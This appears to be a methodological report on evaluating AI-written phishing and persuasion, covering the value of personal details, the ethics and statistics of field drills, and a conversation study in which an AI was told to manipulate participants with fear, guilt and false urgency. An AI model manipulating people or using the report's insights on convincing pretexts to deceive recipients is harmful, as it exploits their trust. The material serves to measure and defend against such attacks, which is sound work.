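Suppose a generic email succeeds 6% of the time, an email with correct personal details 12%, and one with wrong details 2%. If the AI gets the details right 90% of the time, the overall success rate is 11%. At 60% accuracy the rate is 8%, and at 40% it is 6%, the same as for the generic email. Heiding and colleagues judged 88% of their AI's profiles to be accurate and sufficient. Another 8% were about the right person but had too little detail, and 4% were about someone else. An attacker who starts with only a common name would probably get fewer accurate profiles.

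Before the results come in, someone should check the facts in each email, or in a random sample of emails. The evaluator can then report click rates separately for correct and incorrect emails. Without this check, nobody can tell whether a newer model gets more clicks because it writes better or because it confuses fewer people with their namesakes.

### Personal data in AI persuasion

Experiments on opinions are much larger than those on phishing and mostly find small gains from personal data. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with AI models. Some models were given the person's initial opinion and reasons, and some were also trained on participants' demographic and political data. Personalization added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an average effect of 8.5 points, and no method of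 personalization added more than 1 point.

Other changes to the AI mattered more. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. For open models, using a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies added 2.3 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were about the same size but had different later training from their developer differed by 3.5 points. An evaluator who compares a personalized message from a new model with a generic one from an old model could easily mistake this kind of improvement for an effect of personal data.

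In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) seemed to find a much larger benefit. Their participants debated topics such as school uniforms with a human or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. In some debates, the opponent received data on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. As explained earlier, the often-quoted 81.2% figure doesn't isolate the effect of this data.

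The original paper also reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive with the data than without it, a statistically significant difference. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that result in September 2026 because of a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. Personal data may have helped a lot or not at all, and anyone who cites the experiment as proof that personalization works should use the corrected figure.

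*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for a benefit. In four studies with 1,788 participants in total, messages that ChatGPT wrote to match people's psychological profiles had more influence than messages that weren't personalized. A psychological profile is closer to what motivates someone than their age or education is, so the result fits the gains from motivational matching described earlier.

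Hackenburg and Margetts found that their tailored political messages did no better than untailored ones, but they don't think this rules out a benefit either. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stress that they tested only one model with one way of prompting it, and that they expect later experiments to find advantages to tailoring.

### Why details may help a pretext more than an argument

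These experiments don't contradict the larger gains in phishing, because personal details serve a different purpose there. In an argument for school uniforms, knowing the reader's age may help the writer choose an example, but it doesn't make the claims any more likely to be true. A pretext, the invented situation in a phishing email, is a claim about who is writing and why, and a personal detail can be evidence for that claim. If an email mentions a project that only a few people know about, the reader has some reason to think one of them wrote it.

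Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how strong that reason can be:

Odds that the email is genuine, given the detail = odds before × P(detail | genuine) / P(detail | phishing)

Suppose a reader thinks the odds that an unexpected email is genuine rather than phishing are even. If 60% of genuine emails of this kind and 2% of phishing emails mention the project, the mention raises the odds to 30 to 1. A wrong detail lowers them. Starting again from even odds, if 1% of genuine emails and 10% of phishing emails get the reader's job wrong, that mistake lowers the odds to 1 to 10. Readers don't do this calculation, but they may react roughly as if they did.

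This would explain why the coworker's name seemed to matter most in Francia and colleagues' survey, since an outsider is less likely to know it than a job title. It would also explain why errors do so much damage. In Braunschweig, the AI used only public facts, and its invented senders were outsiders such as conference organisers. Those facts could make an email more relevant to the reader, but anyone could have looked them up, so they were weak evidence that the sender was genuine. An AI with access to a stolen mailbox might therefore gain much more from personalization than these models did.

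The effect should also shrink as AI makes personal details more common in phishing. If 30% of phishing emails mentioned the project instead of 2%, the mention would raise the odds that an email is genuine only to 2 to 1. But readers may take years to adjust, and until then they will trust such details too much.

No experiment has yet used the same personal facts in both an argument and a pretext, so this explanation is still a hypothesis. The large persuasion studies also gave the AI people's opinions and demographics rather than their projects and coworkers, so some of the difference between the two fields could come from the kind of data rather than the message's purpose.

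### Separating the facts from the choice of lure

Personal information can raise clicks even if none of it appears in the email. An AI that learns that someone is a chemist can send them an invitation to a chemistry conference, and the invitation may work just as well without mentioning their research. A drill with four versions of the email can separate this effect from that of the facts themselves. The click rates here are invented:

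| Version | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Best generic email | 6% |
| Lure chosen for the recipient, no personal facts in the text | 9% |
| Same lure, with correct facts | 11% |
| Same lure, with wrong facts | 4% |

In this example, personalization adds 5 percentage points over the best generic email, 3 from the choice of lure and 2 from the facts. Wrong facts lower the result by 5 points compared with leaving them out, so including facts helps on average only if the AI is right more than about 71% of the time.

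This division matters because the two parts call for different defences. Removing personal details from staff web pages could help a good deal if most of the gain comes from the facts, but will achieve little if most of it comes from the lure. An attacker can often choose a suitable lure from a job title or a department's staff list, which most organisations can't hide.

This comparison should include only people the AI found something about, and the evaluator should assign them at random to the four versions. This avoids the main problem with the Braunschweig headline. To keep everything else the same, the AI can first write the email with correct facts, then remove or replace those facts to make the other two versions of it. The wrong facts should be invented rather than taken from a colleague, so that the drill doesn't reveal one employee's information to another.

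## Running and analysing a field experiment

The evaluator has to settle most of a field experiment's design before sending the emails, because they can't correct a flawed comparison afterward. The main example here is a trial comparing emails in English with emails in the recipients' own language, but most of the steps also apply to testing cultural fit and personal details.

### Permission and consent

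A trial needs the agreement of the employer's head of security and, in many countries, a data protection officer and a works council, which represents staff. Academic researchers usually also apply to an ethics committee, known in the US as an institutional review board. Zhuo and colleagues had approval from an ethics committee and the organisation's chief information security officer.

Consent is the hardest issue, because people who know they are in a phishing trial read their email more carefully. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tested 4,554 employees of a Swiss company after their review board waived informed consent. They argued that the trial would have been less realistic without deception, and that the deception did participants no harm, since staff already knew that the company sent such emails and the worst consequence of failing was a mandatory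 training session. They also justified it on the grounds that everyone got a full explanation afterwards and had 60 days to withdraw their data, which 14 people did.

Menon and colleagues got a similar waiver from a full review board for the phishing part of their study of refugees and students. They explained the study to everyone afterwards, and 9 of 354 participants withdrew.

Other trials have had less outside scrutiny. In the earlier 15-month company study, Lain and colleagues didn't apply to their review board, because the company ran the drill and gave them only anonymised data. Their university's rules allowed this, but no independent body assessed whether the deception was justified. A language trial should go to a review board, because the evaluator chooses each person's language for research rather than training.

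Using personal data needs its own justification. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, relied on the employer's "legitimate interest" in security, one of the legal grounds for using personal data under EU law. Records of the languages people speak at home need more care than records of clicks, because they can reveal ethnic origin, which EU law specially protects. The employer can replace names with random codes before the evaluator sees any results, and should promise that managers won't see individual results.

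*A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a hypothetical university that finds its phishing drills too simple. Its engineers train a language model on the staff's own email correspondence and use it to write phishing emails to them. The results would show what an attacker with stolen mailboxes could do. But staff wrote those emails for their colleagues, and a model can repeat private details from its training text. An evaluator can test a similar lure with an invented project and a colleague who has agreed to appear as the sender.

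### Choosing participants and recording their languages

Participants should be a random sample of the whole workforce, since volunteers may be unusually interested in security. Tóth and colleagues left out IT security staff and anyone else who knew the emails' contents in advance.

The language setting on someone's computer is a poor guide to how well they read. Menon and colleagues gave refugees the LEAP-Q, a questionnaire about a person's proficiency in each of their languages and how often they use it. Interpreters translated the questions and recorded the answers, because many of the refugees weren't fluent readers even in their own languages. Everyone named Kiswahili as their dominant language, and nobody felt comfortable answering the questions about their English. An English form would probably have missed the people with the weakest English.

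*Why They Ignore English Emails* found that people who lacked confidence in their English were especially likely to ignore English emails. The evaluator should therefore ask people about their confidence as well as their reading skill, and about which language they expect from their employer, bank and colleagues. A general staff survey some weeks before the trial can include these questions without mentioning phishing.

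What the comparison means depends on the language employees normally use for work email. The Swiss company operated in four languages, and the researchers had every phishing email translated into the recipient's work language. They pointed out that an attacker could guess this language from a person's name or branch location. Employees at such a company normally receive email in their own work language, so an English one might look odd.

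### Writing matched versions

A translator translates each lure into the second language. Someone who hasn't seen the original then translates that version back, and the evaluator compares the result with the original. If "Please check these figures by Friday" comes back as "You must check these figures by Friday", the translation is more forceful than the original, and the trial would partly measure the effect of pressure.

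Back-translation is good at catching changes of meaning but poor at catching awkward style, because the second translator may turn a stiff sentence into a natural one. A panel of native readers, like the one described for cultural fit, should therefore also rate how natural each version sounds. It also helps to write half of the lures in English first and half in the other language first. Otherwise every email in the recipients' own language would be a translation, and any stiffness would bias the comparison against that language.

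The subject line, the sender's name and the linked page all need translating too. For *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), an experiment on recognising phishing links, native speakers adapted everything except the web addresses for German and Japanese participants. A language trial should also use the same address in every version, since a more suspicious address in one version could change the click rate by itself.

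### Sampling lures as well as people

Suppose a trial uses four lures, and writing them in the recipient's own language raises their click rates by 2, 6, 12 and 20 percentage points. The average gain is 10 points, with a standard deviation of about 8. Another four lures might have given an average of 5 or 15. Sending the original four to a million people would measure their average gain almost perfectly, but it wouldn't show how much the recipient's language would help other lures.

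The standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimated average gain, therefore has two parts:

SE² = τ² / J + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / n

Here τ is the standard deviation of the language effect between lures, J is the number of lures, and n is the number of messages sent in each language. The click rates are p₁ for the recipient's own language and p₀ for English. Adding recipients shrinks only the second term. With τ = 8 points and four lures, the first term alone gives a standard error of 8/√4 = 4 points.

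If 15% of recipients click on the English emails and 25% on the others, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Lures | 1,000 messages per language | 4,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Sixteen lures with 1,000 messages per language give a more precise answer than four lures with 100,000.

With four lures, the 95% confidence interval is wider than the usual two standard errors either side of the average, because four values give a poor estimate of τ. Even with unlimited people, it would extend about 12.7 points either side, so an observed gain of 10 points could occur when the true gain is zero. With 16 lures it would extend about 4.3 points. The Melanesian trial described earlier had only two lures of each kind, so its result for "personal requests" may not hold for other personal requests.

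The same calculation widens the 95% interval for GPT-4's advantage in the authorship trial by Bethany and colleagues. The interval given earlier, −0.1 to 2.5 points, accounts only for chance variation among recipients. But the advantage also varied between the three lures, from −0.3 to 3.7 points. Treating these lures as a sample of possible lures gives an interval of about −4 to 7 points.

The evaluator should draw some lures at random from each type of phishing on a broad list, such as the types staff have reported over the past year. Twenty rewordings of the same parcel notice would add little, because language probably affects them all in much the same way.

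### How much lures and workplaces vary

In Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023), in *Evaluating Organizational Phishing Awareness Training on an Enterprise Scale*, staff at an Israeli financial institution received three rounds of phishing emails. Together with three larger datasets, their trial gives an idea of how much results differ from one lure to the next:

| Trial | Size | Spread between campaigns or lures |
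|---|---|---|
| *Different Seas Different Phishes* | 36 organisations, 96 campaigns, 68,743 emails | Generic campaigns: average click rate 7.2%, standard deviation 6.2 points. Spear phishing: 18.1% and 11.0 points |
| Tóth and colleagues | 20 companies, 31 lures, over 13,000 emails | 0% to 36% of recipients acted unsafely |
| Lain and colleagues, 15-month study | 14,733 employees, 8 lures | About 6% to 17% of recipients reported the email |
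| Hillman and colleagues | About 4,500 staff, 6 lures in two of the rounds | 4.6% to 34.5% clicked |

These are differences in how well whole emails work. The effect of language could vary less between lures, since a lure that does badly in one language may do badly in the other too.

Some of the spread is also due to chance. The 36% in Tóth and colleagues' study came from a lure sent to only two of 30 groups, or about 90 people. But the rates for lures sent to at least 19 groups still ranged from 0.6% for a notice about an encrypted message to 10.8% for a request to update personal information.

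Differences between small workplaces are especially easy to overstate. Hillman and colleagues found that click rates at nine bank branches had a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points. But each branch had only 11 to 41 people, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9.5 points if everyone were equally likely to click. The figures are therefore no evidence that people at some branches were more likely to click than people at others.

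A difference between lures can also be mistaken for an effect of personalization, as in the Braunschweig drill. In their first round, Hillman and colleagues compared personalized emails about holiday gifts and parking with a general email about COVID-19. The personalized emails got about three times as many clicks, but people may simply have cared more about gifts and parking.

When campaigns differ this much, counting every email as separate evidence can be misleading. *Different Seas Different Phishes* concludes that manufacturing and industry handled phishing more safely than other sectors. Staff there clicked on 7% of all emails, compared with 8% in ordinary service companies. But a few very large campaigns dominate these totals. If each campaign counts equally, the average click rate is higher in manufacturing, at 11.8% compared with 8.6% in services. The study reports the sector differences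 as highly significant, but this 3.2-point gap between campaign averages has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so it could easily be chance.

The study's comparison of spear phishing with generic phishing is more robust. The click rate for spear phishing was 1.4 times that of generic phishing when every email is weighted equally, and 2.5 times when every campaign is. The second difference is also too large to attribute to chance. But because the choice of weights nearly doubles the ratio, an evaluator should choose them before seeing the results.

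### How many messages a trial needs

To detect a rise in the click rate from 4% to 6%, the number of messages in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

n = 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,860

The 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives 80% power, so the trial would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. The total is about 3,720 messages.

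Detecting an interaction takes far more messages. Suppose the recipient's own language raises clicks on personal requests from 4% to 6% but leaves clicks on company notices at 4%. The interaction is 2 percentage points, the same size as the rise above. Detecting it requires four groups instead of two, and each must be about twice as large because the estimate combines the chance errors of all four, so the total is about four times as large, or 14,900 messages. An interaction of 1 point would need about four times as many as that, or nearly 60,000.

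These figures don't account for variation between lures. If the gain from language averages 2 points but varies between lures with a standard deviation of 2 points, a trial with 20 lures needs about 3,060 messages in each language instead of 1,860. With seven lures, no number of messages would reach 80% power.

The totals are counts of messages, so each person can contribute several. If 3,000 staff each receive 5 of the 20 lures, the trial has 15,000 messages, or 375 for each combination of lure and language. Tóth and colleagues similarly spread 31 lures across their staff, sending each person at most ten emails and never the same lure twice.

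### Assigning, sending and debriefing

For each message, a computer should randomly choose the lure and the language within each office and job type, so that every office gets both languages in equal numbers. Lain and colleagues randomised the order and timing in the 15-month study, so no single lure always came first.

The evaluator should test every version on a few accounts before the trial starts. In *Different Seas Different Phishes*, a technical contact at each organisation checked that the emails arrived and looked right, and that the tracking recorded only human actions. Zhuo and colleagues piloted their drill on 12 members of the security team. A language trial needs these checks in both languages, since a filter may let one version through and block the other.

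Someone also has to be able to stop the trial. At the university that Bethany and colleagues studied, a committee of trusted staff met before each launch to limit the psychological impact. In the 15-month study, the company cancelled a fake message from its chief executive because it had caused confusion. Any such committee should include speakers of both languages, because a lure that seems harmless in translation may touch on a recent death or a local dispute.

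The log should record the usual drill counts and the time of each event, but nothing that people type. In the 36-organisation study, counting continued for seven days after the last email to allow for people on sick leave or holiday.

After the final count, all participants should get an explanation in both languages, whether or not they clicked. It should cover what the trial tested, why participants could not know in advance, what the log contains and how to withdraw. The evaluator should report withdrawals separately for each version, because people who felt embarrassed about clicking may be more likely to withdraw.

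### The statistical model

A simple comparison of two percentages would treat every message as independent. In fact, some people click on almost anything, and some lures work on almost everybody. A mixed logistic model allows for both. Let p be the probability that a particular person clicks on a particular message:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁L + β₂T + β₃LT + β₄R + β₅LR + m + u + vL + a + bL

L is 1 if the message is in the recipient's own language and 0 if it is in English. T is 1 for a personal request and 0 for a company notice. R is how far the person's English reading skill is above or below the staff average.

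| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | Starting level: an average reader who gets a company notice in English |
| β₁L | Effect of the recipient's own language on company notices |
| β₂T | Difference between personal requests and company notices in English |
| β₃LT | Extra effect of the recipient's own language on personal requests, which is the interaction |
| β₄R | Effect of English reading skill on clicks on English emails |
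| β₅LR | How much the language effect depends on English reading skill |
| m | The month, to allow for holidays and learning |
| u | This person's general tendency to click |
| vL | How far this person's response to language differs from the average |
| a | How well this lure works in general |
| bL | How far this lure's language effect differs from the average |

The model is "mixed" because it combines fixed effects, the β terms, with random effects for people and lures. It treats the people and lures as samples and estimates how much each varies. A trial at several workplaces also needs a pair of terms like a and bL for each workplace.

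The term bL serves the same purpose as τ in the earlier formula, but on the log-odds scale. Suppose 4% of people click on the average English lure and writing it in the recipient's own language raises this to 6%, an odds ratio of 1.53. If b has a standard deviation of 0.5, the click rate would rise from 4% to 9.5% for a lure whose b is one standard deviation above average, and fall to 3.7% for one whose b is equally far below. Leaving out bL would ignore this variation and make the confidence interval too narrow.

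Models with this many terms sometimes fail to fit. If that happens, the evaluator should drop vL before bL, because differences between people average out much better over thousands of people than differences between lures do over twenty lures.

In their main analysis, Tóth and colleagues found that appeals to altruism had the strongest link with unsafe actions, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. But only six of the 31 lures appealed to altruism, and their success rates ranged from 0.8% to 36%. The lure at 0.8% was the plainest request for help, with the subject "Can you assist me with this?" Six results that vary this much are weak evidence about altruism in general, however many people received the lures. Tóth and colleagues checked their main results with a mixed logistic model that had random effects for the person and the month, but they list none for the lure.

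The model gives odds ratios, which the evaluator should convert to click rates for a report. The analysis should include everyone who was sent a message, not only those who opened it, so that it captures any effect of the subject line. Recording the main outcome and data exclusion rules before the trial keeps anyone from choosing them to suit the result.

### Faults and how to spot them

**Link scanners.** False clicks from software that follows links make two versions look more alike than they are. If scanners follow the links in 5% of messages, true click rates of 4% and 6% appear as 8.8% and 10.7%, and the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.2. Signs of a scanner include clicks within seconds of delivery and clicks from a single network address on nearly every email. The 36-organisation study removed such clicks using the network address together with the user-agent, a line of text that identifies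 the visiting program. The scanners' user-agents named older programs than the ones people used. Even with this filter, a click was certain to be human only when someone went on to enter data.

**Unequal delivery.** Some of the refugees in Menon and colleagues' study lost access to the email accounts they had been given, and Google's spam filters blocked many of the phishing emails sent to participants' personal accounts. The low response therefore partly reflects emails that people never saw. An evaluator can detect this problem by comparing delivery rates for each language and lure before looking at clicks. In a real attack, though, unequal delivery may be part of the advantage of using a small language, because Spero and colleagues expect filters to work less well for languages with little available text. An evaluator can measure this effect separately by sending both versions to test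 accounts with the filter switched on.

Employees who spot a lure may warn their colleagues. A warning about "the fake budget email" protects readers of both versions, so it makes the language effect look smaller. In the 15-month company study, about 10% of reports came within five minutes of an email's arrival and 30–40% within half an hour, so warnings could spread quickly too. If they do, the first person in each team to get a lure should click more often than those who get it later. Tóth and colleagues split staff into 30 random groups to limit such warnings, and Hillman and colleagues sent several lures at once.

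Giving everyone on a team the same version also limits warnings between people who received different versions, but the trial then needs more people. The required sample size is multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is team size and ρ is the correlation between teammates' responses. With teams of 20 and a correlation of 0.02, the trial needs 38% more people.

**Learning from earlier messages.** Click rates at the Israeli institution fell from 25% to 13% to 7% over three rounds. Tóth and colleagues saw unsafe actions at European companies fall from 8.5% of emails in January to about 4.2% at the end of the year. Learning may not explain all of either drop, because the Israeli lures changed between rounds and the European companies' lowest month was August, when most staff were on holiday. Whatever the cause, drops this large would distort a trial that sent one language before the other.

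The effect of feedback on later clicks is hard to predict. In the Swiss trial, Lain and colleagues looked at people who had fallen for at least one email. Among those who were then warned that another failure would mean mandatory training, 6.6% clicked on all three emails, compared with 15.0% of those who got no feedback. But in the 15-month study, the half of the staff who saw a training page after a mistake made 3,593 clicks, while the other half made 3,087. A language trial can avoid this problem by showing clickers an ordinary error page and explaining the experiment at the end. If the employer insists on immediate feedback, randomising the order of the languages will ensure that it affects both equally.

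Adding each person's earlier clicks to the model can create bias. Hydari and colleagues explain that the people who have had feedback are those who clicked, so their later behaviour mixes the effect of the feedback with their general tendency to click. The comparison between languages doesn't need the earlier clicks, because the computer chose the language of each message at random.

**Advance briefing.** A briefing can protect staff from one version of the email more than another, and researchers can't detect this from the log if everyone was briefed. Advice to look for spelling mistakes in English, for example, may do little to protect staff from a well-written email in another language. If the employer requires a briefing, it should be in both languages and give only general advice. Briefing a random half of the staff before the trial and the rest afterwards would show whether the briefing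 changes the language effect.

**Language confounded with country or job.** In *URL Inspection Tasks*, German participants fell for fewer phishing links than Americans did. They read the material in German but also lived in another country, so the comparison can't separate the two effects, as with the multinational drills described earlier. Job differences can also be misleading. In the 15-month study, women and men seemed to differ until the researchers accounted for how they used computers at work. A quick check is to compare the age, job, office and English skill of the people who received each version. Large differences mean that the random assignment failed or that the software didn't follow it.

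### Protecting small language communities

People are easier to identify when few of their colleagues share their language. "Tongan speakers in the finance department" might describe three people, and a click rate of 33% would mean that one of the three clicked. The evaluator should combine small groups before anyone at the employer sees the results. Spero and colleagues didn't name the country where they ran their trial, which protects both the staff and the government.

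Publishing the emails needs more caution too. Tóth and colleagues published their English templates so that others could check and repeat the work. That is reasonable for common English lures, which criminals already have in large numbers. A tested, well-written lure in a small language is much rarer, so it is safer to publish a description and share the text only with researchers who ask for it.

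The trial could also damage trust that people need. If staff conclude from the debrief that emails in their own language are dangerous, they may start to ignore genuine health notices or requests from their community. It is better to advise them to confirm any unexpected request by phone or in person, whatever its language.

Menon and colleagues took more precautions than most. The International Rescue Committee, which helps refugees settle, trained every team member who worked directly with participants, and the interpreters came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as did most of the participants. But the study also showed how much power trusted researchers have. Many refugees handed the team their travel documents while filling in questionnaires, despite being told to keep such records private. The phishing emails later appeared to come from the university that had run the refugees'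 digital safety workshops. For people who depend on a few institutions for help, an invented sender that mattered less to them would have been a better choice.

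## Using surveys, paid conversations and simulated victims instead

A developer testing a model before release can seldom phish real employees. It would need an employer's permission, thousands of staff and months of preparation. There are cheaper substitutes, but they measure different things:

| Test | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rating task | How suspicious or convincing a message seems | Any decision to act |
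| Stated intention | What people say they would do | Haste, habit and the cost of a mistake |
| Paid conversation | Signing, donating or investing small sums | A busy inbox and a false sender |
| Simulated victim | Whether one AI model persuades another | People |

### A conversation experiment with 10,101 people

Google DeepMind used paid conversations to test its model Gemini 3 Pro. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues recruited 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India through crowd-working platforms. Each study covered one of three topics: public policy, investments or health supplements.

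Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with the AI for at least five turns, without knowing that it had been told to win them over to one side. One version of the AI was also told to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. The other was given no such tactics and was told not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

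Everyone then gave their view again. A belief counted as strengthened if someone who started out neutral or leaning towards the favoured side moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale. It counted as flipped if someone crossed from the other side.

Finally, participants had two chances to act. They could sign a petition about the policy and donate part of a bonus of about £3 to a campaign group. In the investment task, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake an extra sum of about £1 on their chosen funds. In the health task, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious. These are the shares of participants with each outcome, calculated from the published counts:

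| Topic and outcome | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Investment: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
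| Investment: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Both versions of the AI clearly beat the cards at changing beliefs about policies and investments. On health, the AI given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Participants found the AI less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, which Akbulut and colleagues think may be due to its safety guardrails. The health cards were also a stronger baseline, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

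The AI changed actions much less than beliefs. Compared with the cards, the version told to manipulate raised the share of people whose investment beliefs strengthened by 32 percentage points, but it raised the share who staked their bonus by only 10 points and the share who asked for an adviser by only 3. Of the six actions, only signing the petition and staking the bonus rose significantly. Even staking the bonus is a loose measure of compliance, because people staked it on the mix of funds they had chosen, even if the AI had argued against that mix. A developer who measured only beliefs would have found a much larger effect.

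The study is a better guide to behaviour than a survey, because some of the actions cost participants money. But it does not test phishing. In the investment and health tasks, participants thought they were trying out an AI platform, so they didn't have to judge whether a sender was genuine. Akbulut and colleagues also say they did not assess the use of AI to write deceptive material for other people's campaigns, which is how a phisher would use it.

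### What the differences between countries show

Akbulut and colleagues compared India with the UK and the US on every outcome, and 22 of the 24 comparisons were significant. The UK and the US were more alike. In the appendix, 7 of the 12 comparisons between them were not significant (the main text gives 9 of 14).

They conclude that results from one country may not carry over to another. That is sensible, but these tests pooled the people who talked to the AI with those who only read cards. The tests compare how often people in each country changed their minds or acted, so they don't show that the AI had a different effect in India.

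Two invented cases show the problem. As in the study, two people talk to the AI for every one who reads cards:

| Case | Country | Cards | AI | Effect of AI | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UK | 20% | 30% | +10 points | 26.7% |
| 1 | India | 40% | 50% | +10 points | 46.7% |
| 2 | UK | 20% | 40% | +20 points | 33.3% |
| 2 | India | 40% | 30% | −10 points | 33.3% |

In the first case, the pooled rates differ by 20 points even though the AI has the same effect in both countries. In the second, the pooled rates are identical, although the AI persuades people in the UK and puts them off in India. The right quantity to test is the interaction:

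Interaction = [p(AI, India) − p(cards, India)] − [p(AI, UK) − p(cards, UK)]

The same test can use odds ratios, which is how the study reports its main results:

z = [ln(OR in India) − ln(OR in the UK)] / √(sum of 1/count over the eight cells)

Here each OR compares the AI with the cards within one country. The eight cells are the numbers of people who did and didn't act, in each group and country. The published tables aren't enough for this calculation, because the only one that separates the AI from the cards combines the countries. Akbulut and colleagues say they aim to release their data, which would make the calculation possible.

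Even then, the test could detect only a large difference. Assuming petition-signing rates in both countries were close to the overall rates, the study's group sizes would give the test 80% power only if the AI's odds ratio in one country were about 1.7 times that in the other. The overall odds ratio for signing was only about 1.3.

The policy issues and investment funds also differed between countries. Indian participants discussed farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the status of gig workers, while Americans discussed public broadcasting, Medicaid and facial recognition. The printed health materials appear to be the same everywhere, so health is the best topic for testing for an interaction with country.

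All the published materials, including those for India, are in English, and the paper mentions no other language. The study therefore provides no evidence about language match.

### Counting manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether an AI that uses more manipulative tactics is more successful. An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and turning people against another group. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the AI told to manipulate and in 8.8% from the AI given only a goal. Yet the two versions did about equally well on all four policy outcomes.

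People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it attacked another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No individual tactic was significantly associated with what people did.

These associations don't show that fear backfires, because the AI may have used fear when someone was already resisting. Testing whether it backfires would require choosing the AI's tactics at random.

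Still, the comparison between the two versions is a strong reason not to score text alone. A phishing evaluation that counts urgent phrases could rank a blunt email above a quiet, plausible one that gets more clicks. Counting tactics is a reasonable way to check whether a model will try to manipulate people, but it can't replace measuring how people respond.

The counts are also uncertain. The AI judge was right on 94.8% of clear examples but only 57.3% of a harder set, which was scored against two people's labels. Experts agreed slightly more with the AI judge than with those two people, but agreement was low in both cases. A precise percentage of guilt-inducing emails means little when people can't agree on which emails appeal to guilt.

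### Checking ratings against real clicks

People seem to click much less often than they say they would. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, respondents said they would open the link in 32–43% of the AI-written emails, depending on the level of detail. In Braunschweig, recipients clicked on 10.4% of delivered emails that AI had personalized. The two groups differed, as did the emails they saw, but a gap this large is a good reason not to report stated intentions as click rates.

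In an earlier pilot, *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), 24 people ranked text messages written for them by GPT-4 and by students, then marked the point in the ranking above which they thought they would be deceived. The mark was meant to make the rankings more informative, since somebody can rank a message first out of twelve and still not believe it, but it is still a person's guess about their own behaviour.

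Ratings could still be useful if they put messages in the right order. Hakim, Ebner and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)* by having 97 undergraduates rate emails from 1 (definitely safe) to 4 (definitely suspicious). The emails included 84 phishing messages from an earlier field experiment, in which 158 other people had each received one a day for 21 days without expecting any phishing.

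Emails that students found more suspicious had received fewer clicks, but the rank correlation was only −0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to just below zero. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, the less suspicious of two emails would have received more clicks about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The correlation is weak partly because the field data are noisy. Each email went to only about 40 people, and 40 of the 84 emails got no clicks. An email with a true click rate of 3% has a 30% chance of getting no clicks from 40 people. If half of the variation in click rates was chance, the correlation with the true rates would be about −0.31, which is stronger but still too weak to choose between two versions of an email.

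Students also tended to find an email less suspicious when it followed a very suspicious one, so an evaluator should show emails in random order. Evaluators should also keep scores for emails separate from scores for people. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* used a ten-minute version of the test with 40 emails to score how well each person told phishing from safe messages. Such a score doesn't show which email would deceive the most people.

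Expert ratings predicted clicks better in a larger trial. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, analysed a drill in which 12,511 employees of a US financial technology company each received one email. Security staff had sorted the emails by difficulty using the NIST Phish Scale, which combines the number of warning signs with how well the story fits the workplace. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones.

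The labels clearly correlated with click rates, but it is doubtful that the scale produced the labels. The appendix lists a bounced-email notice from Google as easy, a notice about a restricted phone as medium and a performance review as hard, even though all three have 16 warning signs and the highest score for workplace fit. The experts may have relied on their own sense of what people would click on. That could also be a useful proxy, but a different team might not reproduce their judgments by following the scale.

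Low suspicion also doesn't necessarily mean that people would click. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated real spear phishing emails 1.61 points more suspicious than harmless ones, but AI-written spear phishing emails 0.36 points less suspicious than harmless ones. The AI-written emails evidently looked genuine, but people ignore plenty of harmless emails too.

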